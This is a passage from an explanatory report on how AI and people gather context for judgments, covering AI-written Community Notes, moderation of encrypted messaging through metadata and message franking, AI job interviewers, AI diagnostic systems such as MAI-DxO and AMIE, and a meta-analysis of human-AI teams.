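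The AI's advantage was largest on health, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where good sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker note that their AI writer could not run reverse image searches or use SynthID, Google's tool for detecting its AI watermark. This result therefore reflects missing tools more than a special human talent. The models were built for speed and low cost, and developers have since released much better ones, so the trial probably understates what an AI writer can do today.

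### R Street's success rate

R Street, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, looked at every AI note writer on X over seven months. These 24 accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones, the reverse of the order in Li and Bakker's trial. This comparison is less fair than the trial's because the two groups wrote about different posts. Many human notes dealt with cryptocurrency spam, for example, and 17.6% of them said the post was not misleading, an option that AI writers don't have.

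R Street prefers a measure that it calls the verdict success rate:

$$\text{verdict success rate} = \frac{\text{notes shown}}{\text{notes shown} + \text{notes rated not helpful}}$$

AI notes scored 88.8% on this measure and human notes 68.5%. The measure counts only notes that got enough ratings for a verdict, to avoid penalizing writers for a shortage of raters. Most notes never get that many, so the 88.8% covers only 6,391 AI notes, about a fifth of the total.

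Another weakness of the measure is that it leaves out notes the political filter blocked, even though the system is supposed to catch notes that fail to convince both sides. If X shows nine of a writer's 100 notes, raters reject one and the filter blocks the other 90, the writer's verdict success rate is 90%. R Street also estimates that 6,193 of 7,040 AI notes awaiting ratings would succeed if people rated them. The estimate assumes that neglected notes are as good as the ones that attracted attention, which nobody has checked.

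Despite these doubts, the two studies together make a good case that AI writes notes at least as well as the average volunteer, and writes far more of them. R Street calculates that raters supplied 304 ratings for each AI note that X showed, compared with 908 for each human one. AI's share of the notes shown has also risen fast. In R Street's data, AI accounts wrote 13.9% of them. By May 2026, according to the tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, AI had a part in 53.6% over the latest seven days, though this figure includes notes that an AI drafts at a person's request and people then improve.

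### Do people flag and rate better?

People kept the other two jobs because X's rules gave them those jobs. Under X's guidance, quoted in BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*, AI writers can propose notes but "humans still decide what's helpful enough to show". That is a decision about who should have authority, not a finding that people are better at the work.

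The most relevant evidence on flagging comes from the reasons raters gave for marking notes "not helpful". They gave "note not needed" as a reason in 50.6% of these ratings for AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. R Street describes an AI note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. It concludes that AI is good at checking claims and worse at judging whether a post needs checking.

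This evidence is weaker than it looks. The AI writers mostly worked from posts that people had flagged, so an unnecessary note is partly the flaggers' mistake. AI notes also drew somewhat fewer "not helpful" ratings overall, which narrows the gap. On posts that R Street classed as satire or jokes, X showed 25.9% of AI notes and only 6.6% of human ones. One developer says his AI writer improved after he strengthened its satire filter. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would let people and AI choose from the same stream of posts and have a separate panel judge which posts needed a note.

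Waiting for people to flag a post delays a note during the hours when it would do the most good. Unlike encrypted messages, posts on X are public, so software could scan them within minutes.

Rating is harder to assess because a note counts as good when human raters with different views like it. An AI rater could therefore at best match them. An independent test would need another standard, such as professional fact-checkers' verdicts or the change in readers' beliefs that Wojcik and colleagues measured.

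Goyal and colleagues analysed 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. They estimated how closely each person's ratings followed the quality of the notes, after allowing for viewpoint. Some people were consistently more informative than others, but the standard algorithm gives everyone equal influence. When the researchers gave more weight to the informative raters, they needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. However, they still judged quality by what other raters thought, so someone who was right when nearly everyone else was wrong would get less weight.

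Raters can also coordinate their ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate down a note correcting one of the channel owner's posts. X had been showing the note, which lost its "helpful" status about 24 hours later. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused this, but such campaigns could exploit the way the model handles new raters. It treats them as politically neutral until they have submitted enough ratings, and neutral raters' opinions count most towards a note's score.

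R Street suggests adding AI raters whose votes carry less weight than human ones. This seems worth trying, given how much harm delay does. But an AI can only predict whether people who disagree about politics will both find a note helpful. X would still need human ratings on a random sample of notes to check whether the predictions were right and whether they had drifted. That would take much less volunteer time than rating every note.

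### When readers search for themselves

Community Notes contributors do the searching for readers. It would be simpler if readers did it themselves, and there is evidence that they can learn to. Wojcik and colleagues cite research in which professional fact-checkers judged websites better than both students and historians with PhDs, apparently because they left the site to see what others said about it, a practice called *lateral reading*. People who stay on an unfamiliar site tend to inspect it directly, judging it by its design or its "About" page, which are also easy to fake.

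Lateral reading has improved students' judgments in school trials. In one trial, by Wineburg and colleagues, teachers in an urban school district gave high-school students six lessons on it. These students improved more at judging whether online material was credible than students in similar classes that had ordinary lessons.

Experiments by Aslett and colleagues seem to contradict this. The researchers asked people to judge news stories and encouraged some to search online first. Searching made people *more* likely to believe false stories.

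The two results are compatible if the effect of searching depends on what people search for and what they find. A student who reads laterally asks who runs a site and whether other people trust it. Aslett and colleagues' participants were mostly trying to find out whether a story was true, and nobody had taught them how. Few reliable outlets use the wording of a false headline, so someone who pastes one into a search engine is likely to get other sites that repeat the story, which looks like independent confirmation. Consistent with this explanation, the increase in belief was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality results.

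In the airport example, a search for "airport under water after last night's storm" might bring up five more copies of the post. A reverse image search would find the 2017 report, and a search for the account's name might show that it has posted fake disaster photos before. All three are ways of gathering context, but the first could leave the reader more convinced of the false claim.

The trials also used different material, because teachers need examples for which good evidence exists. Outside lessons, false stories often circulate before any reliable source has covered them, so even a well-chosen search may find little. Newness can't be the whole explanation, since Aslett and colleagues saw the same effect with stories that were months old.

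Researchers could test this explanation by randomly assigning people to do no searching, to search as they please, or to search after a lesson in lateral reading. All three groups would judge the same mixture of new and old stories. The mixture should include true stories, because a lesson that only made people suspicious of everything would also reduce belief in false ones.

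## Encrypted messaging: moderation without access to content

Community Notes depends on volunteers being able to see the posts they check. A messaging company that uses end-to-end encryption carries only scrambled messages, so its moderators can't see the text, photos or videos in them.

The company still has a good deal of data about the conversation, called *metadata*. Meta's *Our Approach to Safer Private Messaging* (2021) lists whom users contact, when they send a message and where they are at the time. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, calls a moderation method *content-oblivious* if it does not need the company to be able to read content at will. The main content-oblivious methods are analysing metadata and acting on reports from users who choose to share a message they have received.

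### Judging accounts by their behaviour

If an account created yesterday messages 300 strangers in ten minutes, the messaging company can suspect spam without reading the messages. It can also limit the size of groups or how often people can forward a message, which slows the spread of harmful messages without the company having to identify them.

Meta uses a similar method to find adults who may be a danger to teenagers. In a letter to the US senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) describes software that analyses dozens of combinations of metadata and public signals, such as a teenager blocking an adult or someone repeatedly searching for suspicious terms. Meta makes it harder for the accounts it flags to find or contact teenagers, and disables those that show several of the signals.

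In 2025 this software flagged more than 265 million Facebook accounts and 135 million Instagram accounts. These flags were not bans, and Meta didn't report how many accounts it disabled or how many it flagged by mistake. So many accounts were flagged that most of their owners are presumably harmless. Even if a million of the 400 million accounts belonged to abusers, only one flag in 400 would be right. That may be accurate enough for hiding an account from teenagers, but not for banning its owner.

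When a platform has stronger evidence against some accounts, it can use links between accounts to identify others. In early 2025 Meta removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for leaving sexualised comments or requesting sexual images. It then removed another 500,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to them. Here too, Meta gave no error rate.

### How a reported message reaches a moderator

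The recipient of an encrypted message can read it, and so can report it. But the company has no readable copy to check the report against, so a recipient could invent a threat to get someone banned. To prevent this, Facebook (now Meta) introduced *message franking* in 2016, a term taken from the marks that post offices put on mail.

Franking uses a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a text into a short code. Anyone with both can recompute the code, but finding a different text that gives the same code is practically impossible. *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2021) quotes Facebook's technical description of the method. Suppose Dan sends Maya the message "I know where you live":

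1. Dan's phone picks a random number $N$ and packs it together with the text to form $M$. It computes a first tag, $T = \text{HMAC}(N, M)$, encrypts $M$ and sends both to Facebook. The tag reveals nothing about the text.
2. Facebook uses a secret key $K$ to compute a second tag, $R = \text{HMAC}(K, T \,\|\, \text{context})$. The context includes the sender, the recipient and the time, and the symbol $\|$ means that Facebook joins the two pieces of data together. It forwards everything to Maya.
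3. Maya's phone decrypts the message and recomputes $T$. If the result doesn't match, the phone discards the message without showing it.
4. If Maya reports the message, her phone sends Facebook the decrypted text, $N$, both tags and the context. Facebook recomputes both tags. If they match, Dan's account sent exactly those words to Maya at the recorded time.

Maya can't forge a report because she doesn't have $K$. Dan can't send a threat that Maya sees but can't report, because her phone would reject it in step 3. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) reports that Facebook's first version had a flaw in this second protection, but that researchers have since designed protocols with strong security proofs.

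Franking also protects people who receive illegal images. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021) points out that these recipients can prove they received the image and didn't originate it. But the sender can no longer plausibly deny to Facebook that he sent the message. He can still deny it to everyone else, because only Facebook can verify the tags, as the Facebook engineer Millican (2018) explained in a talk.

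Some people worry, and others hope, that governments could use the same tags to trace who first sent a message. *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability* argues that this would take only minor changes to the app. But the random number $N$ stays on recipients' phones, so an investigator would need a recipient to cooperate or Facebook to change how the app works.

Once Facebook has verified a report, a moderator or software has to decide whether the message breaks the rules. Franking is a process check, so it can prove that Dan wrote "I know where you live" but can't show whether he was threatening Maya or telling her he didn't need directions.

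### When the reporter leaves something out

Moderators usually need the surrounding messages to tell the difference, and many reporting systems include some of them. Under ordinary franking, however, a dishonest reporter can omit a message without anyone noticing. Namavari and Ristenpart propose that the company keep four counters per conversation, recording how many messages each person has sent and received. It attaches the current counts to its tags. Here is an invented conversation in which Dan's reply crosses with bad news:

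| What happens | Maya has sent | Dan has received | Dan has sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maya sends a joke | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The joke reaches Dan | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Maya sends "My dog died this morning" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dan sends "Ha, brilliant" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The news reaches Dan | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If Maya reports only the last two messages, Dan looks cruel. The counters show the moderator that the report omits an earlier message from Maya. They also show that Dan had received only one message when he replied and that the news was the second to reach him, so he replied before the news arrived. Timestamps alone wouldn't show this, because a message can leave Maya's phone well before it reaches Dan's.

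Namavari and Ristenpart prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, users can't fake the message order or hide the gaps. It would take a trial to find out whether moderators would make better decisions with this information.

### Letting people explain themselves

Context can also come from the person whose message or post is under review. The best-known attempt to use such context concerns posts on Facebook and Instagram, not encrypted messages. In 2021 Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that can overrule the company on individual posts, considered a cartoon of a character with a Turkish flag for a face. The character was choosing between two buttons, labelled with the claims that the Armenian genocide was a lie and that the Armenians had deserved it. Meta had removed the cartoon as hate speech, but a majority of the Board thought it condemned hatred. The Board recommended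 letting people state in their appeals that their post condemns hatred.

Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) dates the new option to August 2023 on Facebook and November 2023 on Instagram. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, Meta received over seven million appeals against hate-speech removals in February 2024, and eight in ten people who appealed added context. Of those, one in five said they wanted to raise awareness and one in three said they were joking.

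These figures show that people want to explain themselves, but not whether their explanations changed any decisions. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) credits the option with limiting wrongful removals of satire. Writing for Meta in *H1 2024 Bi-Annual Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2024) says the option helps reviewers see when an exception applies. Neither report gives the share of removals that Meta reversed with and without an explanation.

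The effect may not be large, because someone who posted real hatred can select "it was a joke" as easily as a satirist can, and nobody questions them. The insurance interviews worked better when claimants had to give details that someone could check. Meta could measure the effect by hiding the explanations from reviewers in a random sample of appeals, then asking a separate panel which posts Meta should have restored.

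Appeals can be informative even without explanations. Before users could explain their appeals, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of images that Meta removes automatically. The Oversight Board found that 215 people appealed and 98% of them won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

### What providers say works

Pfefferkorn surveyed online services about how they deal with abuse. She contacted 58 people connected with more than 50 organisations between April and June 2021, and analysed responses from 13 people from 11 of those organisations. They answered for services including WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger, Instagram's messaging and a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users.

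All 13 used reports of abuse. Twelve accepted them inside the app and ten accepted them through other channels, such as email. Ten used human review of content, nine used metadata and nine used automated scanning of content. Respondents also chose the most useful of three methods for detecting each kind of abuse:

| Type of abuse | Automated content scanning | Metadata | User reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
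| Child sexual abuse imagery | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation, such as grooming | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Harassment and threats | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Copyright and similar infringement | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Adult sexual content | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Bots | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |

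(The rows don't add up to 13 because some people didn't know, declined to answer or said the question didn't apply.)

User reports came first or tied for first in every category except child sexual abuse imagery. One likely reason is that targets of harassment know about it and want it to stop, whereas people who trade abuse images do not want to report each other.

These answers are opinions rather than measured outcomes. Pfefferkorn didn't define "most useful", so one person may have meant the method that finds the most abuse and another the cheapest. Each answer counts equally, whether the service has 2,000 users or WhatsApp's two billion, and three of the seven votes for user reports on harassment came from the three smallest services. Services that don't scan content are also poorly placed to judge scanning. Among the nine that did scan, scanning overtook user reports for phishing, by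 four votes to two, but user reports still led for harassment and hate speech by five to one.

User reporting can be the most useful method available and still be inaccurate. Pfefferkorn cites a trial in which Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, and only about 10% of the reports were "actionable". This figure may not apply to private messages, because people are probably better at recognising a threat against themselves than a false claim about the news. It also doesn't show how much misinformation went unreported.

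### Child-abuse reports before and after encryption

Meta began encrypting personal conversations on Messenger by default in December 2023, according to its *Building end-to-end security for Messenger* (2023). US companies must report the child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), so reports from before and after the change can be compared. The NZ Herald reports that NCMEC counted 36.2 million incidents in 2023 and 29.2 million in 2024, a fall of 19%. Facebook accounted for the largest share of the drop, and NCMEC told a US Senate committee that encryption was the "likeliest factor".

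Encryption seems to explain most of the missing seven million reports better than the cause Meta gives in its letter. Meta says that companies had begun to combine many copies of the same viral image into one report, and that this contributed significantly to the fall, but NCMEC had already separated the combined reports before it compared the two years. At least one Meta employee expected a fall in the company's numbers. On the day of the launch, the employee wrote, "There goes our CSER numbers next year", referring to Meta's published enforcement figures, according to a court filing quoted by IBTimes UK.

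The EU provides a comparison that doesn't involve encryption. In December 2020, EU rules stopped companies from voluntarily scanning messages for abuse material. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) says that reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption allowed scanning again. Companies could still use metadata and user reports then, but these evidently didn't make up for the lost reports. The exemption expired on April 3, 2026.

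More recent totals are harder to interpret. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.4 million reports of online enticement, up 158% in a year, but a 2024 law had required companies to start reporting it. Members of the public sent 170,000 of the year's 21.3 million reports, or 0.8%. That share understates what users contribute, since a company that passes on a user's complaint presumably counts as the source.

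A report also does not always lead to a child's rescue. More than 10% of the companies' reports in 2025 contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened. According to The Washington Times (2026), Meta sent nearly 11 million reports that year but often gave investigators too little information to pursue them. The newspaper adds that police closed 28% of the reports from Facebook and 36% of those from Instagram.

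### How much protection is lost?

Critics of encryption argue that nothing can replace scanning when everyone in a conversation wants the abuse to continue. Scanning usually works by *hash matching*, in which software reduces each image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the list they share with companies. The analysts make the difficult judgement, and software applies it to millions of copies. With end-to-end encryption, the company has no image to compare.

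Defenders of encryption reply that it also protects journalists, activists and ordinary users from hackers, dishonest employees and governments, and that much moderation is still possible with it. Kamara and colleagues conclude that platforms can use user reports and metadata to detect significant amounts of harassment, spam, misinformation and child sexual abuse material without weakening encryption. They add that researchers need to measure this better.

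User reports might also catch more child abuse than they do now. In Pfefferkorn's survey, only eight of the 12 services with in-app reporting let users report child sexual abuse imagery specifically. She cites a small Facebook study in which people who shared such images without malicious intent, for example out of outrage, outnumbered malicious sharers by three to one. Some of their recipients would presumably report the images. Grooming is harder to catch through reports because a child would have to make them. In another survey she cites, most minors felt confident about using reporting tools, but fewer than half had used them to report a potentially harmful encounter.

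In 2021 Apple and a group of academics each proposed a system that would check for known abuse images without giving the company access to everything else. Scheffler and Mayer, in *SoK*, describe the main objection, that governments could press companies to search for other material, such as political dissent. Apple put its plan on hold within weeks. A milder option is a filter on the recipient's phone that shows its results only to the recipient. This could help someone recognise a scam and would let them choose whether to report it, but it would not stop a recipient who wanted the abuse images.

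The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of abuse in mind. For known abuse images, the fall in reports after Meta's change and during the EU's ban is good evidence that companies detect much less without scanning. For harassment, the loss is probably small, since the target can still report it and franking makes the report trustworthy. For grooming, the providers were divided, and the new reporting law has obscured the trend. Pfefferkorn asked companies that switch to encryption to publish detection rates for each kind of abuse before and after. The number of children police identified and protected as a result of those detections would be even more useful, because a fall in that number would be much harder to attribute to a change in how companies count.

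## Hiring and diagnosis: AI systems that ask the questions

Moderators who can't read a message have to wait for someone in the conversation to report it, but recruiters and doctors can ask people for the information they need. Interviewing seems like a job for people even where AI judges the answers better, because a good interviewer has to put someone at ease and notice when an answer needs a follow-up. AI accounts already gather context for Community Notes at least as well as the average volunteer, and experiments in hiring and medicine have now tested whether AI can also interview.

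### An AI interviewer with a human judge

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the largest experiment, at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. An AI voice agent interviewed the first group by phone, human recruiters interviewed the second, and the third could choose either. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision.

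Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide of up to 14 topics, such as commuting, career goals and work experience, and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

| Outcome | Human interviewer (13,557 applications) | AI interviewer (40,103 applications) | Relative increase |
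| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.70%) | 3,904 (9.73%) | 12% |
| Started the job | 763 (5.63%) | 2,653 (6.62%) | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 626 (4.62%) | 2,172 (5.42%) | 17% |

These differences are all very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but they are modest in absolute terms. For every 1,000 applications, AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people still in the job a month later. The figure of 70,000 applicants often cited for the study is also a little high, since the main comparison uses 53,660 applications and some people applied more than once.

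Chicago Booth's summary, *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, overstates the effect on retention. It reports that, among people who accepted an offer and started work, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days. By the paper's counts, 82% of starters stayed in each group (626 of 763 and 2,172 of 2,653). The 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started. So the AI interviews led to more hires, who were about as likely to stay as those interviewed by humans. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the hired workers were no less productive.

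That is still a good result, and the company's recruiters hadn't expected it. In a survey, 61% of them predicted that AI interviews would be lower in quality, and 48% predicted lower retention.

### Better questions, or a second pair of eyes?

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected more of the information that recruiters need. Its interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers, and half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. A busy recruiter may skip a question, but an AI asks it as reliably on the thousandth call as on the first.

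Some of the gain could come from separating the interviewer from the judge, though, which a company could do without AI. Recruiters judged the interviews they conducted themselves, but they had taken no part in the AI interviews they reviewed. A fourth group, in which recruiters judged one another's interviews, would have tested this explanation.

Human recruiters also ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, while the AI did so in about 7% of its interviews. Some of the AI's extra hires may be applicants a recruiter would have dropped after a few questions. If the recruiters had simply become more lenient, those extra hires would probably have left sooner. They didn't, although one month is a short test.

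When the AI had done the interview, the recruiters gave the interview less weight in their decisions and the language test more. Human review became the bottleneck once interviews were easy to arrange. Among successful applicants who applied remotely, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The AI reached applicants slightly sooner, but the whole process took a median of 22 days instead of 19.

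Most applicants didn't mind the AI. Of those who made a choice, 78% chose it, perhaps because they could do the interview at any hour. But 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI, and another 7% because the system failed. The AI group did better overall despite these losses. A smaller share of that group reported gender discrimination (3.30%, compared with 5.98%), but only 14% of recipients completed the survey. The counts printed beside those percentages also give 3.4% and 6.4% instead.

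These were short, structured interviews for entry-level jobs, and Jabarian says voice AI is probably best suited to that kind of work. The study also didn't measure whether the AI could catch applicants who lied, which is what insurers and airports want from an interview. PSG had no say in the analysis, but Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position there after the study ended.

### Diagnosing a patient one question at a time

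Diagnosis is a harder test than hiring because a doctor has to choose each question based on the last answer, while a recruiter's questions are mostly known in advance. In most medical exams for AI, the model receives the whole case at once. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* on October 22, in which the model had to find the facts itself.

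*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, describes Microsoft's test, SDBench, which begins with a few lines about a patient. The doctor or AI being tested can then ask questions, order medical tests or give a diagnosis. A second AI model holds the complete case file and reveals only what it is asked for. If the doctor or AI orders a medical test that the patient's real doctors never did, this model invents a plausible result. The researchers then compare the diagnosis with the correct one and estimate what the visits and medical tests would have cost.

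Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one underlying model play five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases. The second picks up to three tests per round, preferring those that would distinguish between these diseases. The third argues against the current leading diagnosis, the fourth monitors the cost, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

In one case, the patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working without the five roles, suspected a nerve disorder, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's gastric bypass and lack of fruit in their diet, ordered a vitamin C test and correctly diagnosed scurvy.

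On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians who couldn't. On 325 more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. The costs on the hard cases help to show how well each participant chose what to ask for:

| Participant | Correct diagnoses, hard cases | Estimated cost per case |
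| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Most of the advantage over physicians comes from the underlying model, since GPT-5 alone was already far more accurate than they were, though its testing was expensive. Adding the five roles raised accuracy by only about four percentage points but cut the cost by 35%. The version with a budget cost less than half as much as the physicians did, so it could not have gotten its answers by ordering every available test.

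### What the simulation leaves out

The study's biggest omission is real patients. Everyone in it questioned a model that had the whole case file, but real patients forget when the pain began, play down how much they drink or mention the important symptom on the way out. The study is good evidence that AI can choose what to ask, but it can't show whether a frightened or confused person would give the AI a usable answer. The simulation also didn't let anyone listen to a chest or see that a patient looked ill.

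The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they were generalists working alone. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that specialists or whole teams would normally handle cases this hard. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) made a similar complaint about an earlier version of the study, in which 21 physicians had worked without textbooks or colleagues. In the published version, access to references raised the physicians' score from 22% to 36%, still far behind the AI system. How much colleagues would have helped remains unknown.

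EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study did not measure treatment quality or patient outcomes, and that the costs are estimates, not hospital bills. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

The scores also don't separate finding the facts from interpreting them. In a separate study of emergency cases, researchers gave an OpenAI model the patient's history, so it didn't need to ask for anything. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. That gap is much smaller than Microsoft's, but the cases, models and scoring were all different, so comparing the gaps reveals little about how much good questions contribute.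 Microsoft could find out by swapping the transcripts, so that the physicians and the AI each diagnose from the facts the other collected.

AI may be less reliable early in a case, when the questions matter most. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which models were accurate about the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A questioner needs such a list to decide what to ask next. This may partly explain why MAI-DxO, which has to keep one, wasted less money than GPT-5 alone.

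### When patients have to know what to say

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants, chosen at random, could use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

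When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the people without a chatbot. The models alone identified the right kind of care to seek in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

Participants often left out details the models needed, because they didn't know which ones mattered. The models frequently mentioned a relevant condition among several others, and the participants failed to pick it out. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated patients, but the results did not predict how real people would fare. This is a good reason to be cautious about Microsoft's 83%, which also depends on a simulated source of information.

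The three models are old, and today's would probably ask more questions and explain better. But the trial still shows what goes wrong when the patient, who knows least about medicine, has to decide which facts are relevant. Only the patient can supply the facts, but a doctor or an AI has to ask for them.

### AI takes the history and a physician reviews it

Google designed its medical AI, AMIE, to lead the conversation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a version that took the patient's history but was not allowed to give individual medical advice. The system then wrote up the case, with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient, for a physician to review later. A group of primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job under the same rules. Actors played the patients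 in 60 scenarios.

AMIE took fuller histories than either group of clinicians. It scored 64.2% on asking about "red flags", the symptoms that suggest something dangerous, while the two groups scored 40.0% and 51.7%. It followed the ban on giving advice in 90.0% of consultations, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and more often than the physicians. After review, the notes and messages first drafted by AMIE were also better than those first drafted by clinicians.

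The comparison probably understates what clinicians can do, because physicians don't normally take a history while avoiding all advice, and these physicians had little practice at it. The score of 64.2% also means that AMIE never asked about many red flags. A physician who reads the write-up afterwards may not notice, because a summary doesn't show which questions were missed. The reviewing physician would need a list of questions that should have been asked, and a way to ask the patient any that weren't.

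In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE has since taken histories from real patients with urgent concerns before they visited a primary care clinic. Patients chatted with it by text at home, and their doctor could read the conversation or a summary beforehand. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six chats.

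Zero stops in 98 conversations is only partly reassuring, because if AMIE caused a dangerous moment in 3% of conversations, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 98. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that AMIE takes a better history than a nurse would. It took place at one hospital and was funded by Google's parent company. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, concludes that AI can safely gather histories under supervision but that doctors still write better treatment plans.

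### Does adding a person improve the result?

In both the hiring experiment and the AMIE studies, AI asks the questions and a person decides. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether people and AI together do better than either alone. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

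On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, which was often the AI. The difference was small but fairly clear, at 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* of −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than people alone by a much larger margin, 0.64 standard deviations.

Across the meta-analysis, combining people with AI led to gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone got 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

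Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose an AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share $f$ of its errors but spoils a share $b$ of its correct answers. Together they are right in

$$a(1-b) + f(1-a)$$

of cases. This is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

To improve on an AI that is right 80% of the time, a reviewer must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely. A reviewer who corrects 30% of the errors and spoils 10% of the right answers would lower an 80% AI to 78%, though they would probably remember the errors they fixed. People who are good at the task themselves can tell more easily when to overrule the AI.

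The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI lowered performance when the task was to make a decision, but results were significantly better when the task was to create something, such as a piece of text. Only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, so the finding about them is less certain.

### What the meta-analysis doesn't cover

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before most of today's models. A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues found the same problem with a newer model. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Jabarian and Henkel also cite experiments in radiology and fact-checking in which people gave AI predictions too little weight. Better models make it harder for a human reviewer to improve the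 overall results, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that the reviewer might wrongly change.

The meta-analysis has much less evidence on dividing the work. In nearly all the experiments, the AI made a suggestion about a case and a person then decided the same case. Only three assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, and their results were too uncertain to show a gain or a loss. PSG and Google both divided the work that way, and both got better results than when people did all of it. Neither experiment included a group in which AI also made the final decision, so they can't show whether the human judge helped.

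There are also reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. A company may need someone who can answer for a rejection, and an applicant may want someone to appeal to. The meta-analysis did not measure either of these benefits, and they might justify a small loss of accuracy.

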